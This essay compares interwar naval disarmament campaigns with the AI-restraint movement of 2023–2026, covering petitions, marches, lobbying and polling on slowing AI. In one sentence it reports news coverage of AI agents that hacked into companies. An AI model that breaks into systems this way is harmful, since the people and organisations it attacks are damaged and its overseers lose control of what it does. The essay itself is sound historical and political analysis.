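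The peace groups had their best chance when the officials disagreed. France wanted a consultative pact, in which the powers would promise to confer in a crisis, and many American campaigners took up the idea. Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, offered a limited version without telling Washington. Hoover overruled him, fearing that voters would see it as a military commitment and that the navy's supporters in the Senate would use it to defeat the treaty. Hoover then telephoned Thomas Lamont, a partner in the Morgan bank, and asked him to talk the Foreign Policy Association out of campaigning for the pact. Its leaders agreed to wait and to consult the White House before doing anything more.

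The Senate approved the resulting treaty by 58 votes to 9. Many campaigners were lukewarm because they had asked for reductions, and the treaty let the United States expand its cruiser fleet. Hoover was also considering public opinion, which he followed closely on disarmament. He knew that most Americans expected a cruiser fleet about as large as Britain's. The public wanted a treaty but would have objected to one that left the US Navy weaker than Britain's.

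### The petitions of 1931 and 1932

The League of Nations had been preparing a general disarmament conference since 1925, to cover armies and air forces as well as navies. It opened in Geneva in February 1932. Campaigners had years of notice, so they organised on a larger scale than they had ever attempted for a naval conference. A British petition had almost half a million signatures by May 1931. In the United States, a convoy of 150 cars drove from California to the White House, collecting signatures for complete disarmament and women delegates, and the Navy Band escorted it at the end. In London, 20,000 people filled the Albert Hall to hear MacDonald, the Conservative leader Stanley Baldwin and Lloyd George.

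The cause had become respectable enough for a prime minister and two of his predecessors to speak at such a rally, but supporting it required little of them. British officials went to Geneva with no new naval proposals, and the Admiralty was again asking for seventy cruisers. Gibson, who would act as head of the American delegation, had predicted well beforehand that the conference would "probably go on and on".

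At Geneva the campaigners got unusual access. Eleven international women's groups set up a joint headquarters, and peace groups addressed the delegates at a special session of the full conference and printed a daily journal. But the opening ceremony started late because the League's council held an emergency meeting that day about Japan's occupation of Manchuria.

Hoover made the boldest offer in June, proposing to cut battleships and submarines by a third, and carriers, cruisers and destroyers by a quarter. Fanning suspects that he wanted to distract attention from a dispute over war debts and from the economy, with an election due in November. The plan would have required Britain to give up existing ships, whereas much of the American tonnage allowed by treaty had not been built. A British observer called this tonnage "phantom vessels sailing on the seas of fancy". Japan's navy rejected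 the offer, and France would not disarm without a guarantee of help against Germany. Hitler's government left in October 1933, and the conference adjourned for good the following June.

### The Peace Ballot of 1934–35

British campaigners responded to this failure by organising their largest campaign. WCIA's *‘Wales Tops the Polls’ in the 1935 Peace Ballot* recounts that by the end of 1933 the conference had stalled and Germany had announced it was leaving the League. Robert Cecil, president of the League of Nations Union, Britain's largest peace group, wanted to prove that the public still supported the League. He had been a British delegate at Geneva in 1927 and resigned from the government afterwards.

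The idea came from Ilford, on the edge of London, where a newspaper editor had polled local residents in January 1934. Thirty-eight national societies joined Cecil's committee, and half a million volunteers took forms from door to door. Everyone aged 18 or over could sign. The headquarters spent £12,000, when a general election cost the parties about £500,000. The organisers had hoped for four or five million votes. Livingstone, Johnston and colleagues (1935), in *The Peace Ballot*, the organisers' own history, give these results from June 1935, when they had counted 11,559,165 forms:

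| Question | Yes | No | Yes as a share of all forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should Britain stay in the League of Nations? | 11,090,387 | 355,883 | 95.9% |
| Should all countries reduce armaments by agreement? | 10,470,489 | 862,775 | 90.6% |
| Should all countries abolish military and naval aircraft by agreement? | 9,533,558 | 1,689,786 | 82.5% |
| Should an agreement prohibit making and selling arms for private profit? | 10,417,329 | 775,415 | 90.1% |
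| Should nations combine to stop an attacker by economic and other non-military measures? | 10,027,608 | 635,074 | 86.8% |
| Should they do so by military measures, if necessary? | 6,784,368 | 2,351,981 | 58.7% |

Arming All Sides' *a vote for peace*, a page by campaigners against the arms trade, rightly says the vote was not pacifist. Nearly three times as many people accepted military action against an aggressor as rejected it. Only 17,482 chose the "Christian Pacifist" answer the organisers allowed, though 2.4 million left the question blank.

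In the House of Commons on 30 July, a questioner told Baldwin, by then prime minister, that three out of four voters supported military sanctions. Hansard (1935) records his reply that some 6¾ million out of about 11½ million had said yes, which is less than 60 per cent. Both figures were correct, because the higher one excludes voters who left the question blank.

The Ballot was a much looser measure of opinion than a referendum, although the political scientist Martin Ceadel called it Britain's first (quoted in Mackley 2011). According to The National Archives' *Votes for Peace*, Cecil put the possible vote at thirty million when he presented the results to Baldwin, so more than 60 per cent of adults had not taken part. The Churchill Archives Centre points out that the organisers kept no record of who voted, and that people who filled in the form may already have been League supporters.

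Members of a household signed the same form, and the volunteers were persistent. Livingstone and colleagues describe with some pride a canvasser who got a vote on the twentieth visit by telling a housewife that her neighbours had all signed and were watching from their windows. Cecil thought the volunteers were better evidence of deep feeling than the votes, and he had a point, because signing a form took a minute, while a canvasser typically called on thirty or forty houses, often more than once.

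The wording of the questions also mattered a lot. The Ilford poll asked about Britain's promise, under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, to help France or Germany if one attacked the other. Residents rejected it by 18,498 votes to 5,898. Cecil's committee asked instead whether "the other nations" should combine against an aggressor, and a large majority said yes. Ilford was only one suburb, polled in early 1934, while the committee's result covered the whole country in 1935. Still, the contrast suggests that many people liked collective security better when nobody named the country Britain might have to fight for.

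Baldwin could accept the Peace Ballot's results without changing policy. The organisers' first aim had been to show public support for the government's stated policy of backing the League. The majority for reducing armaments had voted for reduction by international agreement, and while volunteers were still collecting answers, Japan had given notice that it was leaving the Washington Treaty.

### Why the results differed

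| Episode | Size of the campaign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva conference, 1927 | Letters to Congress, favourable editorials | No agreement |
| US cruiser bill, 1928–29 | Eight weeks of telegrams, letters and testimony | 71 ships cut to 16, then passed |
| London conference, 1930 | 1,200 signatures, pamphlets to 2,400 newspapers | Treaty |
| World Disarmament Conference, 1932–34 | Nearly 500,000 signatures on one British petition | No treaty |
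| Peace Ballot, 1934–35 | 11.6 million votes, 500,000 volunteers | Policy unchanged, naval limits lapsed in 1936 |

The biggest campaigns achieved the least, probably because poor prospects for disarmament led to bigger campaigns, not because their size did harm. Cecil organised the Ballot, which drew eleven million responses, because disarmament was failing. In 1930, two friendly governments were already negotiating, so a campaign of that size was unnecessary.

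International conditions explain much of the pattern. Japan was fighting in China after 1931, and Hitler ruled Germany from 1933. No British or American petition could have changed what those governments wanted. But international conditions don't explain why the 1927 Geneva conference failed, because they were calm at the time.

A leader who wanted a treaty wasn't enough either, since Coolidge had wanted one in 1927 and failed to get it. The difference in 1930 was that Hoover and MacDonald had settled most of the cruiser question beforehand and Hoover was willing to overrule his admirals. The experts disagreed in both years. Hoover could proceed without their agreement, but he needed an admiral like Pratt who could make a respectable technical case for the compromise. Hall sees a "new realism" on both sides in 1930 and attributes it to the two countries' changing power rather than to public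 campaigns.

Fanning ranks the campaigns below memories of the war and the wish to save money as causes of naval limitation. He also thinks they weakened themselves by arguing in general terms, because few of their members understood the technical issues. The British section of Detzer's league, for example, asked for the greatest possible reduction without ever considering the number of cruisers or the size of their guns. Such a demand was easy to sign, but it didn't help the delegates of 1927 choose between six-inch and eight-inch guns.

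Simplicity worked better against the cruiser bill, where the campaigners only had to ask members of Congress to vote no. The bill also had to pass through a committee whose chairman could count the votes against him. Borah had also used legislation in 1921, when he tied his demand for a conference to the navy's funding. The Peace Ballot's organisers deliberately gave up the advantage of an upcoming vote. They wanted to finish well before the next general election so that nobody could call the Ballot a party weapon. This helped them recruit Conservatives as well as Liberals and Labour supporters, but it also meant that no member of parliament had to face the voters when the result came out. A vote in the legislature could also help the other side, and the navy's supporters won the final vote on the cruisers.

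Economic arguments also shifted from opposing warship construction to supporting it. In the slump of 1921, warships looked like a waste of taxes, and the Depression at first made larger navies seem out of the question in both countries. But in 1933 Carl Vinson, by then chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, convinced President Franklin Roosevelt that building warships would create jobs, and Roosevelt gave the navy $238 million from his industrial recovery programme.

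## Who joined each movement, and what did they do?

The naval campaigners drew most of their support from organisations that people had joined for other reasons. In 1921, members of American women's clubs and Methodist congregations heard about disarmament from people they already met every week. Several of the AI groups began with a handful of people and had to recruit members one at a time. That difference probably matters more than the size of the crowds, which were sometimes small in 1921 too.

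### The interwar organisations

Women's groups made up the largest part of the American movement. American women had only just won the vote, and British women over 30 had been able to vote since 1918. Suffrage campaigners had spent decades learning how to fill halls, raise money and lobby legislators, and after winning the vote they could use those skills for other causes. Carrie Chapman Catt, who had led the largest American suffrage organisation, founded the National Committee on the Cause and Cure of War in the mid-1920s. It was a federation of large women's organisations, including the League of Women Voters and the Young Women's Christian Association (YWCA), and its leaders claimed to represent more than five million women.

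The claim was generous, since joining the YWCA did not mean joining a peace campaign, and anyone who belonged to two of the federated groups was counted twice. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which grew out of a women's congress at The Hague in 1915, gives a better idea of how many would join for peace alone. Its American section had only around 13,000 members in the late 1930s, though Dorothy Detzer's lobbying gave it more influence in Washington than its size suggests.

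The Federal Council of Churches brought together most of the large Protestant denominations in the United States, with about twenty million members. During the fight over the cruiser bill, its leaders could ask for a hundred telegrams from each city because they already had a federation of churches there. Each congregation also had a building, a weekly audience and a way to collect money.

The American Federation of Labor had just under four million members in 1921. Its president, Samuel Gompers, sat on the advisory committee that Harding appointed for the Washington Conference, along with Charles Barrett, who led the National Farmers' Union, and Alice Ames Winter, president of the General Federation of Women's Clubs. Harding largely left out the peace groups but included leaders of the organisations whose members those groups were trying to reach, which suggests he thought he needed those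 organisations' support.

Students expected to do the fighting if there was another war. The editors of Princeton's student newspaper assumed that "every sane person favors at least some degree of disarmament". When delegates from forty colleges met in October 1921, 17 days before the Washington Conference opened, they set up a committee "to carry on the agitation", according to Weeren, a former Princeton archivist. They also assured President Harding of their "entire sympathy" with his purpose.

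The National Council for Prevention of War tried to coordinate all these groups. It began in 1921 as the National Council for the Limitation of Armaments, a joint office in Washington for seventeen national organisations, and Frederick Libby, a Quaker, ran it throughout the interwar years. Britain instead had one dominant organisation, the League of Nations Union. At its peak in 1931 it had about 400,000 individual subscribers, who could pay as little as a shilling a year. Churches, trade union branches and other local societies could also affiliate. The Union also relied on rich supporters such as David Davies, the heir to a Welsh coal fortune. When Robert Cecil needed half a million volunteers for the Peace Ballot, he could start with people who already belonged to local branches and societies.

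Members borrowed from other organizations were less dependable than the membership totals suggested, because they had other causes. The churches, for example, had already worn themselves out campaigning for the Kellogg-Briand Pact by the time of the cruiser vote. But borrowing members was fast, and it allowed the Women's Committee for World Disarmament to hold meetings in fifteen states within a month of starting work.

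### The AI campaigners

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, organised the open letters for which the AI movement is best known. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded it in 2014. It does not depend on subscriptions. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it digital tokens worth about $665 million.

ControlAI, a London nonprofit that Tallinn has also helped to fund, focuses mainly on legislators. Its staff brief them individually and ask them to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had agreed.

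PauseAI is closer to a traditional protest group. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in 2023, and volunteers do much of its work. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office that year. One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs PauseAI UK. Laiba Rehman, a volunteer, has put an astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She told Huck, in *The people fighting back against an AI future*, that she cries about it a few times a week.

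PauseAI UK grew suddenly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that both companies were gambling with people's lives. There was also heavy news coverage of AI agents that had hacked into companies. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days. Signing up online is easier than paying even a shilling, so these people are not equivalent to the League of Nations Union's subscribers, but no earlier event had brought PauseAI UK nearly as many.

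In the United States, a group called Irreplaceable has copied the interwar method of working through existing organisations. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national trade unions launched it in August 2026, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed eighteen partners for a national walkout on 20 October, including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen, the union National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race, a campaign that holds rallies in San Francisco. Students were among the intended participants, and Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that they wanted a national freeze and more public oversight.

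Pull the Plug, a British group, is less concerned with extinction than with who controls AI and what it is doing to jobs, privacy and the environment. Its founders were "a small group of ordinary people", according to its website. It organised the March Against the Machines in London on 5 December 2026 with Extinction Rebellion, an environmental group known for blocking roads. The sign-up form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The group also offered buses at whatever price people could pay.

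Trade unions are divided over AI. Nurses', professors' and flight attendants' unions back a bill in Congress that would temporarily ban the building of data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs. Other union leaders expect AI to create jobs and think regulating it is enough, though some of them face opposition from their own members (Arria, 2026, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*).

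Religious groups have begun to take part. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter to the Catholic Church, to protecting "the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Green Christian, a small British charity, cited it in *March Against The Machines* (2026) when inviting its members to the December march. Parents and teachers have campaigned mainly about schools. In April 2026, the children's advocacy group Fairplay published a letter from more than 200 education and childhood organisations, and from medical professionals, asking for a five-year moratorium on AI in American schools. Parents at a New York rally the same day took a copy to City Hall, according to Class Size Matters' *News from our anti-AI rally*.

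The AI movement also has supporters inside the companies it wants to restrain. Irreplaceable's page for recruiting marchers quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. It also quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who thinks "we need to slow down". The interwar campaigners had almost no such supporters in the navy apart from Admiral Pratt.

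### How many people turned out?

The AI protests are growing but still small. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a big technology conference in September 2026, the same month as the surge in Britain. The October walkout took place in 50 American cities and campuses. KQED again found about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's headquarters, the obvious site for the walkout. If other sites drew similar numbers, the national total was around 1,200, though some campuses may have drawn more.

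Reports differ on the size of PauseAI UK's London march of 21 November. The Turkish news agency Anadolu, which spoke to several marchers, put the crowd at "hundreds" in its Albanian-language report, *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put it at around 1,000 without giving a source, and the count may have come from the organisers. Both could be right if slightly fewer than a thousand people marched. Either way, it was probably the largest protest PauseAI had held.

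The turnout on 5 December is less uncertain. Pull the Plug had advertised "a major national demonstration", and Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, reported hundreds of marchers. The report appeared in Socialist Worker, which supported the march and had no reason to understate the turnout. Mills also wrote "hundreds".

| Date | Protest | Turnout | Source |
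|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest, London | 2 | Foot |
| February 2026 | March past AI company offices, London | More than 300 | Anadolu |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout at OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK march, London | Hundreds, or around 1,000 | Anadolu; Mills |
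| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Murden; Mills |

Americans turn out in large numbers for other causes. An estimated nine million people joined the No Kings protests on 17 October, three days before the AI walkout, according to the San Francisco Bay Times article *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026). The protests comprised around 3,000 events, which drew an average of about 3,000 people each, more than a hundred times as many as stood outside OpenAI.

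The interwar crowds are a less discouraging comparison for AI campaigners, because some of them were small. Twenty thousand people came to the Albert Hall in 1931, but Jane Addams's torchlit procession in Washington in 1921 had 500. A senator who saw those 500 women could assume that they spoke for many more, because he knew the clubs and churches in his own state. Today, a government minister who sees 500 people protesting about AI outside Downing Street has to guess how many voters support them.

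### Is the protest manufactured?

Critics have called the AI protests tiny and artificial. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, describes the marchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic on 18 September as "a small but vocal contingent". The headline presents their T-shirts and props as signs of a staged event.

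The critics are largely right about the numbers in San Francisco. The charge that the panic is manufactured also has some basis, since a few very rich people have paid for much of the work on AI risk, and Buterin's gift alone was large. Irreplaceable might also raise suspicion because it appeared in August with a professional website, a careers page and a plan running to 2030.

But funding and planning don't show that a movement's participants are insincere. A committee arranged the Easter meetings of 1921, and nobody now doubts that the women who attended wanted disarmament. Opponents made similar accusations against the interwar groups. Fred Britten, for example, called some of those groups communist.

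The Devon contingent on the December march is also hard to explain as the work of rich donors. Murden describes 35 people who came to London by coach because the company XLinks wants to build a large data centre and battery store near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and local councillor, was worried about water after a dry year. They had already held public meetings at home that drew hundreds of people. PauseAI UK grew from two people to several hundred over three years, which also looks more like ordinary recruitment than donors suddenly paying for a crowd.

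Some people on the left have a different suspicion, that AI companies talk about catastrophe for their own benefit. In September 2026, when company heads were themselves calling for a slower pace, the digital rights group Fight for the Future accepted part of this view in a statement titled *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). A campaigner can quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the need to slow down without believing that Anthropic should decide how.

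### Petitions and open letters

A British petition in 1931 gathered half a million signatures, which showed the government that many ordinary people wanted disarmament. AI researchers have relied more on open letters, which can be persuasive with only a few thousand names because the signatories understand the technology. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that more than 8,000 people signed a 2015 letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, and that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed another against autonomous weapons.

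The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, was much more demanding. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. They asked the laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit.

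The letter's signers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. It eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, but some were poor evidence of commitment. A few early ones were fake, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter. Musk did sign, but he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month.

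Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of the three had signed the pause letter, and the new statement did not require them to do anything.

The institute also organised the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a conditional ban on superintelligence. It went further than the 2023 letter because its ban had no fixed end date. But it was vaguer, because it did not define superintelligence by any measure of computation or name anyone to enforce the ban. This vagueness probably made it easier to attract an unusually mixed group of signatories. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on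 neural networks; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry.

Such a list makes it harder to dismiss restraint as a left-wing or tech-industry cause. Like the naval petitions, it is weaker evidence that the signatories would agree on a law. Bannon and Rice, for example, can both oppose superintelligence but disagree completely about an international inspection body.

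### Marches and hunger strikes

Marching takes more effort than signing, so a march is a better guide to how much people care. The Devon campaigners gave up a Saturday and crossed half of England. A hunger strike requires much more commitment. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office.

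Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if the other leading companies did the same. The London marchers of February 2026 similarly asked company heads to publicly support a pause. Borah's demand in 1921 was conditional in the same way as Trazzi's. A company gives up little by making a conditional promise, and a refusal is awkward to explain.

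The hunger strikers proved their commitment beyond doubt, but there were only three of them. A politician looking for votes would learn more from the half-million Peace Ballot volunteers, who each spent a few evenings knocking on doors. AI campaigners have not yet organised anything similar. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups in September and brought at most about a thousand people onto the streets in November. Even if every marcher had signed up, that is no more than one in twenty. Many of the others must live far from London, so canvassing in their own towns might suit them better.

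### Lobbying, pledges and votes

A lobbyist has to turn a general wish into a specific request that an official can act on. Detzer and her colleagues did this best when a bill was pending, because they could ask legislators to vote against the cruisers. In Britain, where there has been no such vote, ControlAI is trying something similar by getting individual parliamentarians to commit themselves in advance. In September 2026, more than 70 parliamentarians urged the Labour politician Andy Burnham to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

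That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. American campaigners can now ask every member of Congress to co-sponsor it. Passing a measure is usually harder than blocking one, which is all the peace groups of 1928 had to do.

Lobbyists get more attention when legislators fear losing their seats. The Women's Committee for World Disarmament relied on that fear in 1921. In Britain, League of Nations Union branches questioned parliamentary candidates and reported the answers to their members.

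New York parents have tried the same tactic on AI. Before the last mayoral election, a parents' group surveyed the candidates, and Zohran Mamdani promised to consult parents, teachers and students before the city put AI into schools. NYC Public School Parents (2026) recounts that after he won, campaigners handed his survey answers to his officials at the April rally. Class Size Matters complained at the time that he did not seem to be paying much attention. Campaigners can complain when a politician neglects a pledge, but the politician has a reason to listen only if they can credibly threaten to vote for someone else.

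Irreplaceable intends to make that threat in 2028. According to its *Our Plan*, the group plans to recruit members in 2026, assemble a coalition of workers, parents, nurses and faith leaders in 2027, and then press every candidate for federal office to endorse its demands. Legislation would follow in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. According to Constantin (2026) in *Guardrails Alliance*, tech workers and unions have also set up a $5 million super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

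This timetable is sensible for building a movement, but odd for preventing a catastrophe that some supporters expect within two years. Borah needed about seven months to get from his resolution to Harding's first approach to the other powers. He could move that quickly partly because the clubs, unions and churches that supported him already existed, so nobody had to spend a year organizing them.

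### Mass membership or expert authority?

Expert campaigners can refuse to build AI systems, whereas the interwar groups had no warship work to refuse. Belfield argues that AI researchers have had unusual bargaining power because companies compete for a small supply of them. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to apply AI to military work. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The naval movement had no equivalent, because the ship designers and shipyard workers of 1921 wanted the orders for new warships.

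The Maven protest also shows how little one company's staff can achieve alone. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. During a later dispute, two Google employees wrote that organising against each dubious project in turn amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Coxon's resignation had a larger effect outside Anthropic than a single departure could have had inside it, because it sent people to PauseAI.

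Belfield also uses research on expert communities to explain when governments listen to them. Experts have the most influence when an issue is new and uncertain, and when they have access to decision-makers, agree with one another and get involved before politicians have taken sides. He expected their influence to shrink as AI became a more ordinary political issue. If so, they will need public support more over time. The naval campaigns, by contrast, had public support but few technical experts.

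AI campaigners are better prepared for technical arguments than the naval campaigners were, since their supporters include people who have trained the models. Their weakness is that the experts disagree with each other and often work for the AI companies. LeCun has the same scientific standing as Bengio and rejects the premise of a pause. A member of parliament who cannot judge between them may well go by how many constituents have written in, and the Federal Council of Churches would have been more help with that than a Nobel laureate.

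### One demand or several?

In 1921, taxpayers and pacifists supported Borah for different reasons, but both asked Congress for a conference to limit navies. The AI movement is nearly the opposite, because its members share a hostility to the big AI companies but disagree about what should be done about them.

PauseAI wants to stop the training of more powerful models. Pull the Plug wants democratic control and regulation, and Fairplay's signatories want AI out of classrooms for five years. The Devon residents want XLinks to leave Great Torrington alone. Irreplaceable tries to cover everyone's concerns by demanding "a say" over how AI is used, "a stake" in the economy it produces and "a slowdown" of the most dangerous systems. The October rally outside OpenAI was officially about freezing AI development, but the signs there included "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

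A broad list of demands brings in people who would never march about extinction. It may also favour demands that campaigners can win. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of the companies or public bodies responsible for an AI system. One of the main influences on the result was whether the harm was tangible and easy to attribute. British students, for example, forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had lowered their exam grades. Each student could see the grade and knew who was responsible. Campaigners worried about human extinction will have no such evidence until it is too late. The study covers prominent, well-documented disputes, so it probably overstates how often protesters win anything. Even in these disputes, many victories were partial or later reversed.

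Governments and companies can grant winnable demands without slowing frontier AI. A company can move a data centre to another county, a school board can ban chatbots, and a union can negotiate severance pay. Each concession would satisfy some of the people who marched in December and give them a reason to stay at home next time. In 1921 Congress could not so easily have satisfied the taxpayers separately from the pacifists, because both wanted battleships cancelled. The closest equivalent for AI is a data centre moratorium, which would please the residents of Great Torrington and also limit the computing power available for training, although many of the people voting for one would be thinking about their water supply.

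## How many people want AI restrained, and how much do they care?

The London march of 5 December 2026 drew only hundreds of people, but polls suggest that most Americans would like AI development to slow down. Far fewer vote on the issue, which is less encouraging for campaigners because a legislator deciding whether to support a pause would want to know about votes as well as opinions.

### The polls of autumn 2026

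Two national polls began on 24 September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm congressional elections. For one of them, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults over five days. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 per cent of Republicans said "too quickly".

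Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults to choose one of four options for what American AI companies should do (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In a separate question, 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it.

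Other pollsters got similar results that autumn. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. After the election, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose between a "progressive" and a "conservative" statement on each of 17 issues. Its report, *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), gives the statement favouring more AI regulation a 48-point lead, which in a two-way choice means roughly 74 per cent to 26.

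All of these polls are American. Comparable evidence from most other countries is sparse, though an international agreement would need their governments to join too.

### Rules, a slowdown or a halt

People who want safety rules don't necessarily want a halt, but campaigners sometimes cite support for rules as if it were support for a halt. Quinnipiac's results show how much the difference matters. The last row of the table comes from a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit that published the 2023 pause letter.

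| Demand | How respondents answered | In favour | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI systems | Rated their importance | 91% | Quinnipiac |
| Independent safety standards, even if development slows | Supported or opposed | 86% | Quinnipiac |
| Slow down or stop | Chose one of four options | 77% | Quinnipiac |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated | Chose one of four options | 30% | Quinnipiac |
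| Immediate pause until safety is proven | Supported or not | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute |

The last two rows describe nearly the same policy, yet one got about twice the support of the other, probably because the polls gave people different choices. The institute's respondents could support more than one policy. Nearly three-quarters of them supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Quinnipiac made people pick one, and more of them picked the slowdown over the pause. The wording doesn't explain the gap, because the more popular policy required proof that a system is safe, which is a harder condition than evaluating it.

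For a legislator, the 30 per cent is the better guide to how many people prefer a halt to the alternatives, and the two-thirds to how many would accept one. Neither figure is wrong, but the institute was trying to persuade people of a policy it had promoted for two years, so it had an obvious reason to publicise the larger one. Navigator's results call for similar caution because it publishes advice on political messaging, and the "progressive" statement its staff wrote may be more attractive than the "conservative" one. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC have no obvious stake in a pause, which is a reason to give their results more weight.

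Poll respondents also give up nothing by agreeing with a statement. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 59.4 per cent of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". But 65.9 per cent thought it would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", so at least a quarter of respondents agreed with both. Those views are compatible, but a government that had to choose between preventing the first outcome and permitting the second would learn little from them.

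Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked about standards that might slow development, but it was hardly a drawback for most respondents, since 77 per cent wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. A harder test would have been to ask whether they would accept something they disliked, such as a later cure for a disease or a fall in the value of their pension.

Answers also depend on which effects of AI a poll asks about. In the Wisconsin survey, 45.4 per cent thought AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9 per cent thought it would make life worse. When Quinnipiac asked about people's own day-to-day lives, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34 per cent expected more good than harm. Someone who hopes AI will find new medicines but fears losing a job to it could easily answer the first question positively and the second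 negatively.

People who want rules also disagree about who should write them. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question about standards probably attracted some of those people. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, scientific organisations and national regulators were the most popular choices to decide on advanced AI, and the AI companies came fourth. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

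Most people share campaigners' concern about extinction, but many of them seem to worry more about misuse. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 per cent were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent named people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent named AI agents acting by themselves. Many of those who named misuse might be satisfied with penalties for it, which would not require anyone to stop training larger models.

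### When the question mentions China

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters favoured caution even though the question raised an argument that opponents of a slowdown often make, that China would overtake the United States.

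That is a good result for campaigners, but the question made caution easy to choose. Careful development sounds sensible in almost any field, and respondents did not have to say whether they would still want it if the United States fell behind as a result.

Quinnipiac's poll results leave the same doubt. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81 per cent of respondents thought safety should come before innovation and 69 per cent thought it important to stay ahead of China. At least half must therefore have held both views, and the article notes that nobody knows which they would put first.

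In an AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important priority for the government's approach to AI. Slightly under half gave competition with China the same rating, fewer than for any other priority in the article. Republicans cared more about competing with China than Democrats did. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the reporters she could not see why Americans had to copy China on the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it."

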